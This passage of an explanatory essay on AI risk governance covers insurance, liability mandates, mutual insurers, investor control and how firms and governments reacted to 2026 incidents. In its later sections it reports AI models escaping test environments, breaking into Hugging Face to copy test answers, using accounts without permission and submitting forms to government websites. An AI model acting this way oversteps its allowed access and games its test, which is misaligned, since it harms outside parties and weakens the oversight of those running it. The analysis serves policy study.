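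By the same reasoning, a court could find twenty certified banks careless if none had planned for a shared supplier to fail. But it could do so only after the failure, and only if someone with a valid claim sued. Many of those who lost money in the disruption might have had no dealings with the banks.

Contracts can spread a standard without any court or regulator. If large banks refuse to buy from suppliers without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a supplier needs one to stay in the market, even though certification is officially voluntary. But a bank will mostly ask for what protects itself. It has good reason to demand a promise that its customers' data will stay private, but much less reason to pay extra for a report on how the supplier's growth affects the financial system.

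A government has broader reasons, because it may have to pay for emergency services or a bank rescue after a widespread failure. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large deployers consider how a meaningful Hiroshima report could count in a company's favour when they buy AI. If a contract would earn a supplier $20 million and a thorough report costs $100,000, the report pays for itself if it raises the supplier's chance of winning by only half a percentage point. A vague report would be cheaper, so it would pay off even better unless the officials awarding the contract can tell it from a thorough one.

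## Can insurers and investors make firms look further?

A standard can require the bank with the bought-in chatbot to record the losses its customers suffer, but doing so costs the bank almost nothing. Liability insurance can put a price on those losses. The bank pays an insurer a yearly premium, and the insurer pays some or all of the damages if someone successfully sues the bank. If the insurer charges riskier clients more, they pay more now for harm that may be years away.

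Investors influence a company differently, by electing its directors. Many also own shares in other companies that an AI catastrophe would damage.

### How a premium puts a price on danger

Suppose the bank wants $10 million of cover for lawsuits over its chatbot. The insurer might charge $200,000 a year, or $120,000 if staff check every answer about loans. If the checks cost $50,000, they save the bank $30,000 this year, so even a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results has a reason to approve them. The insurer could also refuse to cover an AI agent that can make unlimited payments, or send an engineer to inspect the system before renewing the policy.

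Insurance could matter most for those who cannot pay for the harm they might cause. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000, because they can lose only what they own. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves them $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected losses without insurance.

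The same reasoning applies to the invented company with $1 billion in assets that spent nothing to prevent a $100 billion catastrophe. The table shows what it would spend if it had to buy cover from an insurer that could see how careful it was and charged a fair premium. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Compulsory cover | Spending on care | Chance of catastrophe | Premium | Expected harm to everyone |
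|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 11 | 0.33% | 7 | 333 |
| 20,000 | 30 | 0.05% | 10 | 48 |
| 99,000 | 46 | 0.01% | 10 | 10 |

Even $2 billion of cover removes two-thirds of the expected harm. There is some evidence that monitoring by insurers reduces harm in practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in exchange for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than others, and they became 30% safer.

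### Where the price goes wrong

An insurer can measure how hard a driver brakes much more easily than how carefully a developer tests a model. If it can't tell careful clients from careless ones, it has to charge them all the same premium, so taking more care doesn't lower a client's premium. Clients may even take less care because the insurer will pay for the harm, which is known as moral hazard. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can then do more harm than good, and that requiring companies to hold enough assets of their own may work better.

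A crude premium can still be useful. Suppose the insurer assumes that the company with $1 billion takes no care, and charges it $200 million for $20 billion of cover. The company still spends nothing on prevention, but it now launches only products that earn more than about $208 million, up from $10 million. Trout similarly argues that premiums based only on an AI developer's size and sector could discourage it from releasing dangerous systems too quickly and too widely, even if they did little to make each release safer.

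Insurers also depend on their clients having accidents at different times. Suppose one insurer covers 10,000 companies for $10 million each, and each company has a 1% chance of a claim every year. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $1 billion a year and rarely more than $1.3 billion. If all 10,000 companies use one model and its failures affect them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. If each client pays an annual premium of $120,000, the insurer would need about 83 years of premiums to cover that one year.

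This danger is realistic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. It advises insurers to exclude losses caused by a provider's failure until they can cover such losses. Excluding them protects the insurer, but it means premiums will not reflect the shared dependence that firms already tend to leave out of their risk registers.

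The companies with the least to lose are the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily. Shavell points out that they would be paying for losses they could otherwise leave to the victims. A law can force them to buy insurance, but it may also shut out a small company that can't afford the premium, even if its product does more good than harm.

Finally, an insurer saves money when its clients lose fewer lawsuits, even if they cause no less harm, so it may help them avoid blame. Trout cites research on insurers that mainly taught employers how to avoid discrimination claims, and on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden.

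### What insurers cover now

Much of the AI risk that insurers carry is in policies that never mention AI. An insurer may have to pay for an AI error under a general liability, professional or cyber policy because the wording doesn't exclude it. Trout and colleagues call this silent coverage. The insurer has charged nothing for the risk and may never have asked about it. In surveys they cite, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

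Many insurers are now trying to drop this exposure. Recamara (2026) reports in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* that, since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. The clauses come from the Insurance Services Office, which is unrelated to the standards body ISO. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), by August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no mainstream regulated policy to replace the lost cover. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies too.

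An exclusion gives the bank a reason to be more careful, because the bank must now pay for the chatbot's mistakes. But it also removes an outsider, the insurer, that might have inspected the chatbot. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, but the worry is reasonable, since a company may struggle to say which of its losses involved AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy measures to build a stronger insurance market.

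Start-ups and a few specialist insurers have begun to sell cover written for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), founded by an early Anthropic employee, combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and independent audits, according to VentureBeat. Trout works there, but finished the research for the 2025 article before joining. Trout and colleagues describe the new policies as early and inconsistent. They think cover could reach the billions by 2030 if insurers pool incident data and develop standards and catastrophe models together.

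Catastrophes remain largely uninsured. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit how much the insurer pays for any one error, however many people sue over it.

### A mandate for the largest disasters

Trout mainly asks when insurance reduces harm overall, despite moral hazard. That depends on how badly companies' incentives are distorted without insurance, and on whether the insurer can correct them and has a reason to. Insurance can help most with rare disasters that harm outsiders, because customers already push companies to prevent accidents that would hurt customers. Studies of pollution fit this view. Insurance against frequent, small releases sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks tended to reduce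 harm.

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and that the largest technology companies could pay that much themselves. Insurance would help them more by countering the race for market share, founders' overconfidence and a shortage of safety research than by solving the judgment-proof problem. Each developer would rather leave costly research to its rivals, but an insurer that covers them all gains if any of them becomes safer. Car insurers already fund an institute that rates how well cars prevent crashes. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute rates cars honestly because insurers lose money if its ratings are wrong.

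The $20 billion ceiling is a serious limitation, because it is only 0.2% of the $10 trillion in damages from the earlier example of a catastrophe that kills a million people. Trout answers that preventing the disasters insurers can cover should also make larger ones less likely, to the extent that both have the same causes. That seems right when the cause is poor security or weak monitoring, but it is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause a disaster nobody can insure.

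Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory:

| | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Which harms | Mainly small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Catastrophe exclusions | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Who may provide cover | Almost any insurer, including the company's own subsidiary | Only a financially strong insurer outside the company |

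The last row matters because many large companies own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A developer that pays premiums to its own captive does not have to satisfy an outside insurer.

Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. An insurer charging that rate would break even if it had to pay in full once a decade, so the price probably reflects uncertainty more than a forecast. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. A government could then force insurers to share the risk in a pool, or the developers could insure one another.

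Insurers' record with other disasters is mixed. They have priced nuclear accidents well, and life insurers coped with COVID-19 because their models already included pandemics. But other insurers were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long lockdowns of 2020. Imagining a disaster in advance seems to help even when nobody knows how likely it is. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

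### Liability on the nuclear model

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plants to carry insurance, established who would be liable, and committed the government to paying for losses beyond what insurers could pay. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results.

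*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier developers. It would apply after a "critical AI occurrence", an event that causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Liability would be strict. It would also be exclusive, meaning that victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a bank that used the model. In return, the law would cap damages and require the developer to carry insurance.

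A cap on damages keeps premiums affordable, and a developer could not pay unlimited damages anyway. Trout expects that a cap far above $200 billion would lead companies to build less AI but would not make them more careful. That may be wrong, because under the formula used for the table of compulsory cover, raising the amount a developer has at stake from $200 billion to $10 trillion increases its spending on care from $53 million to $92 million and makes a catastrophe 50 times less likely. Trout also estimates that insurers could cover only a tenth of $200 billion, so developers or governments would have to pay the rest.

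Exclusive liability means victims don't have to sue a dozen companies, but it also frees deployers from liability. A company that switched off a model's safeguards to save money would owe the victims nothing. Trout argues that users have less control over the harm as models become more autonomous. This argument is plausible for a model that escapes during testing, but weaker when the user's choices made the disaster possible.

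The American nuclear system also gives operators a reason to watch one another. According to Reddy, every operator owes an extra premium after a major accident at any plant. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make frontier developers share liability similarly. Suppose each developer owed up to $2 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them. If one developer's carelessness raised the risk of catastrophe by a percentage point, the expected cost to each of the others would rise by up to $20 million. They would have good reason to object, though they might find it hard to see what their rival was doing.

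A reactor is easier to inspect than a frontier model, since it stays in one place and changes slowly. Developers release new models every few months, so an insurer's inspection would soon be out of date. A strong public regulator also oversees American reactors, which makes it hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurers.

### An insurer that the developers own

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. All three authors work for AIUC, which could profit from wider demand for AI standards and audits.

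Insurers have long encouraged their customers to reduce risks. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts that in 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual in Philadelphia that spread fire-prevention practices and encouraged people to build in brick. Members of a mutual pay for one another's carelessness and get back any surplus. They also know the business better than an outside insurer would. Trout found that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective regulators involved mutuals.

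The nuclear industry also has a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no comparable power over its members in the 1990s.

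A mutual insurer owned by frontier developers would have trouble building up enough money. If five members each paid $400 million a year, it would need ten years to save $20 billion. If a catastrophe happened after three years, it would have only $6 billion, so members would have to promise in advance to pay more after an accident. If the catastrophe also ruined the members, they could pay little of what they had promised.

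The mutual's members would also write their own rules. Trout warns that under a negligence standard, a monopoly insurer may prefer to keep industry standards low, because courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with others. Strict liability removes that incentive. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals may not want to share their losses, so the mutual might never form unless the law makes insurance compulsory.

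AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests bringing in outside investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors lend money and earn high interest, but lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. Suppose a developer raises $1 billion this way and pays 8% above the normal rate. If investors accept 6% because the developer improves its safeguards, it saves $20 million a year. These bonds cannot price the risk of human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the payout.

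### Shareholders who own the whole market

A bondholder cares about catastrophe because of its contract, while a large pension fund may care because it owns a small part of almost every listed company. Suppose an AI developer is worth $500 billion. Releasing a model early would add $10 billion to its value, but also create a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would make its shares worthless and cost other companies' shareholders $12 trillion.

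| Owner | Gain from early release | Expected loss on the developer's shares | Expected loss on other shares | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with 10% of the developer and no other shares | $1,000 million | $50 million | 0 | +$950 million |
| Pension fund with 1% of every company | $100 million | $5 million | $120 million | −$25 million |

The founder wants an early release, but the pension fund doesn't. A fund with equal stakes in two rival developers has another reason to prefer restraint, because its return depends on their combined profits. In the earlier example of two developers racing to release, those profits total $12 billion if both finish their tests, $9 billion if only one does, and $6 billion if neither does.

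The fund's interests are still narrower than the public's. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.05%, the fund would expect to gain about $38 million from the early release, because it counts lost share value but not lost lives. It also owns shares in chipmakers and other companies that stand to profit from rapid progress in AI. The fund's managers have little to gain from challenging a developer. A manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn only $12,500 more a year by saving the fund $25 million.

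Shareholders can vote on each other's proposals at a company's annual meeting, although in the United States the results are usually only advisory. In 2024, about 37% of the votes at Apple supported a proposal from the union federation AFL-CIO for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. That is high support for a proposal the board opposed, but the proposal concerned Apple's own use of AI rather than catastrophic risk.

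Such votes have even less influence where a founder holds most of the voting power. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta. If shareholders cast 60% of all the other votes for a proposal that he opposed, it would still receive only 23% of the total.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* notes that the filing also mentions existential risk. These warnings go well beyond the investor filings that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read closely, none of which mentioned dangerous capabilities.

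The warning about insurance is plausible. Trout puts the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, a ninth of the $10 trillion in damages that a disaster with a million deaths would cause. Sellers reports that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. These leave Anthropic with more of the cost of an accident, as long as it can pay.

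Warning investors about a catastrophe doesn't oblige Anthropic to make one less likely. Investors who take the warning seriously could pay less for the shares. They could also press for more caution, but they will have few votes.

Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares, elects a majority of Anthropic's board, while one special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own. If they opposed a proposal to delay a model, it would fail with about 40% of the vote even if four-fifths of all the other votes supported it.

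This structure protects the founders from shareholders who want faster growth as well as from those who want more caution. It would let Anthropic pause at a cost that ordinary investors might not accept. The founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing their vote. Under that pledge, the founder in the table would keep $190 million of the $950 million gained from an early release, so the financial motive to hurry would be weaker but would still exist.

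The trustees have no shares that would rise in value after an early release, so they may be better placed than the founders to choose caution. But they don't answer to the pension fund either. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

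## What do firms and regulators do after a serious AI accident?

Insurers, investors and the managers who fill in risk registers struggle to act on a kind of disaster that has never happened. An accident gives them an example to study and a cost to put in their budgets. It can also lead the public to demand rules for every company.

Suppose a developer's managers think there is a 90% chance that their test environments are sound, in which case an AI model will escape about once in a hundred years. Otherwise the environments are weak, and a model will escape about every other year. The chance of an escape next year is then about 6%. If an escape would cost the company $20 million, the expected loss is $1.2 million, and a control that costs $3 million a year looks too expensive. After an escape, the chance that the environments are weak rises to

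(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 85%.

The chance of another escape in the next year is now about 43% and the expected loss is $8.5 million, so the same control is well worth buying, even if the managers care no more about outsiders than they did before. But they have learned only about escapes, so their estimate of the danger from biological weapons might not change.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

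In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks and was running them in a closed environment. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that the company never meant to release. They got onto the internet, worked out that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to copy them. They also used four accounts on other services without permission. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were fixated on solving the test.

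Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and that most of the models' 17,600 actions achieved nothing. Stan calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, but it had to contain the attack and reconstruct what had happened. Its share of the cost was an externality of OpenAI's research.

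### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside test environment was unintentionally connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a problem in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

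On 9 October, Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes models that exploited a software flaw, got around restrictions on data and on their own web tools, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

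*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that one model submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. Another model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). These episodes did little damage, but Anthropic did not tell the State Department until October about a visa application from May. A more harmful action could have gone unreported for just as long.

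### What the two companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the company's changes up to the end of August, and OpenAI added dated updates to its own account. The table shows the main steps.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Announces strict controls on its research systems, at the cost of slower research, while it fixes the flaws |
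| 28 July | OpenAI | Reports that it has deactivated and encrypted the prototype |
| 29 July | OpenAI | Says that METR and Redwood Research will assess the models' behaviour |
| By 31 August | Anthropic | Has paused cyberattack tests of unreleased models and resumed them with a monitor that blocks escape attempts |
| By 31 August | Anthropic | Has paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, with some still on hold |
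| By 31 August | Anthropic | Has asked outside testers to isolate their systems, check them before each test and watch the models in real time |
| 9 September | Anthropic | Announces an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Reports cutting live web access for its internal evaluations |

According to Anthropic, the METR agreement lets the company's employees share confidential information with the investigators. The last step comes from *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI's later technical report also describes closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents. The table omits Anthropic's training delay in November because the company said no incident had prompted it.

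Both companies acted within weeks, whereas most laws take years. But the accidents were only part of the reason. Anthropic had already begun a company-wide security drive in April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That month it also froze changes to its training environments and found faults in more than 10% of them. It took these steps because it expected its models to attract well-resourced attackers and had noticed problems in training, so warnings can prompt a company to act if it already takes them seriously.

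Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those that outsiders ran. The accidents exposed this gap after months of deliberate effort. Anthropic also used details that OpenAI had published to build a simulation of the break-in and test models in it. A deliberately mistrained model tended to break out and attack simulated outside systems, while the Claude models that Anthropic sells did nothing as bad.

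Most of these changes address escapes and monitoring failures, which had just caused trouble. They protect outsiders as well as the companies, but they don't reduce the risk from many firms relying on one model. The companies had slowed or paused some work, but they kept developing more powerful systems, and "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

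### How governments reacted

On 9 October, the White House told AI companies they must report and fix security incidents involving their models, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The White House described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Aydogan notes that the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement.

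The order came almost three months after the break-in at Hugging Face and one day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms. The forms did trivial harm by comparison, but they targeted the government's own systems. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, also traces the order to the visa forms. A government's reaction may depend on who is harmed as well as on how much harm is done.

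The EU's power to inspect models took effect soon after the break-in, but the AI Act had set that date long before. The accident gave the European Commission a subject for its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and an argument for wider rules. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again, Uuk reports.

### Five companies ask for rules

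The break-in also "prompted fresh calls for curbs on the technology", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). Some came from the industry itself. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five large developers. The table combines its findings with Microsoft's newer proposal, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026).

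| Company | What it proposes | What would constrain the company | What would suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that tests frontier models, and global coordination on slowing releases | The agency could block its own models | A slowdown for everyone could preserve its lead |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre, and state laws that require audits and incident reports | Independent audits | It does not say whether the centre could stop a release |
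| Google | A body that the industry funds and the government supervises | Yearly audits | Developers would certify themselves, and audits would at first check only their own stated process |
| Microsoft | Compulsory government testing before the most advanced models go on sale | Identity checks on buyers of large-scale computing power, which Microsoft sells | The rules would build on practices the industry already has |
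| Meta | Government access to partly trained models and to technical staff | Officials would see its models early | No review before release |

In December 2026, Microsoft proposed that governments set safety standards and place graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research with little human direction. It also called for an outside "safety brake" that can stop high-consequence systems. Microsoft cited the loss-of-control incidents of the previous six months as evidence that once-hypothetical dangers "are now concrete". But it had called for a licensing agency in 2023, so the accidents strengthened a position it already held.

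A company might sincerely want such rules because, like either developer in the earlier example of a race to release a model, it would fall behind if it alone were careful. Anthropic reasons this way in its August post, arguing that a company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, but that stopping a race to the bottom requires coordination between government and industry.

A company might also want rules that cost its rivals more than they cost it, or mild rules that prevent strict ones. Meta's position is the easiest to read this way. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month", and it does not mention outside audits. Google's plan would require more paperwork but would not give officials a general power to refuse a release. Pielemeier and colleagues also note pushback from competitors, including the developer Cohere.

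The two motives can lead to the same proposal, because a rule that binds every company may still most benefit the company that proposed it. A company's support is more convincing when the rule could block one of its own profitable products, as Anthropic's proposed agency could. Even then, a company risks little by proposing a rule until a legislature takes it up. Companies' lobbying over an actual bill, including the clauses they ask lawmakers to remove, will be better evidence of their motives. Lawmakers can act without first deciding which motive is at work, but they have reason not to let the industry write the details. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, similarly wants rules that make developers serve the public interest.

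### The Paris Call

Some of these companies and governments signed a joint declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, on 9 November 2026. The signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. They promise warning systems to prevent "cascading systemic risks" and a common framework for evaluating models.

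The developers also commit to disclosing known risks and to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That would cover situations like the July break-in, which happened inside a company before any release. But they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no deadlines.

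Sources differ on who signed the Paris declaration on AI safety. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries and nine companies; it adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion.

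Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power. It sets no shared limit on risk, so two signatories could accept very different levels of risk and both claim to comply. It may still help regulators agree on what counts as an incident, which they would need to do before enforcing anything together.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

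The American nuclear industry did much more after its own accident. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident destroyed the reactor and damaged public trust in nuclear power. The federal regulator ordered other reactors from the same manufacturer to shut down until their operators had made changes, so companies that had done nothing wrong also lost money.

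By December, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a peer inspection body. Two utility executives later lost their jobs because of its warnings. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because each operator's future depended on the least careful one.

INPO also dealt with a failure to share information. In 1977, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, much as one did at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The Ohio operators noticed in time, but the lesson never reached the staff at Three Mile Island. INPO began collecting reports of such events and sending the lessons to every plant. It also sent inspection teams that included staff from other utilities, and told chief executives privately how their plants compared with others.

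American reactors became more reliable over the following years. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so the improvement can't all be due to INPO. Several conditions helped it to work, and only some of them hold for AI:

| Condition | Nuclear power after 1979 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident threatens the others | Yes | Partly |
| There are few enough firms to organise | Yes, several dozen utilities | Yes, only a few |
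| The firms do not compete for customers | Largely, since most were regional monopolies | No |
| Every firm takes part | Yes | No, Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call |
| A regulator can act if peers fail | Yes, it could close a plant | In the EU, which can restrict market access, but not under US federal law |
| Inspectors agree on good practice | Mostly, and reactors changed slowly | Not yet, and models change every few months |
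| An insurer backs the inspectors | Yes | No |

There are some signs that AI companies share a fate. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to discover its own incidents, and the White House order applied to every AI company. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives had also demanded that OpenAI release more details of the break-in. They may have wanted to learn how to protect themselves, or to embarrass a rival.

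The biggest difference between nuclear utilities and AI developers is competition. A utility in Ohio could not win customers from Three Mile Island's owner, so it had nothing to gain from the accident. A bank that stops trusting OpenAI can buy from Anthropic or Google, so a developer that shares a safety lesson may help a rival recover, and one that admits a near miss may lose business. Even if competition law rules out a joint slowdown, developers could still share accident reports.

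An AI version of INPO would probably need more support from the state than the original did. A law could make membership compulsory, keep reports of near misses from being used in marketing or lawsuits, and let inspectors refer persistent problems to a regulator. Microsoft's proposal includes part of this. It would require companies to report critical incidents, and would separately protect the sharing of near misses and warning signs.

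### Have the companies that use AI reacted?

There is no good evidence on whether ordinary deployers, such as banks and retailers, changed anything after the 2026 incidents. The large studies by Saeri and colleagues and by McKinsey both finished collecting data before the break-in.

Companies that deploy AI models could easily conclude that the incidents did not concern them. The models had run with reduced safeguards, in tests that no bank would carry out, and Anthropic's new rules for outside testers expressly exempt customers who use models with normal safeguards. The bank that bought its chatbot from a supplier might therefore reasonably have left its risk register unchanged.

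It would still have had reasons to look again. An AI agent that goes to extremes to finish a narrow task could cause trouble inside a bank. Microsoft recommends that every agent have an accountable owner and permissions limited to its task. A deployer can arrange both without access to the model's training. A company that downloads models from Hugging Face could also check what it would do if the platform had to close for a week.

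The annual reports that US companies file in early 2027 should give the first broad indication of whether the accident made them consider systemic risk. A new warning about hackers with AI tools would describe one more risk to the individual company. A bank would have considered systemic risk if it had asked its supplier how many competitors use the same model and had prepared for all of them to lose it on the same day.
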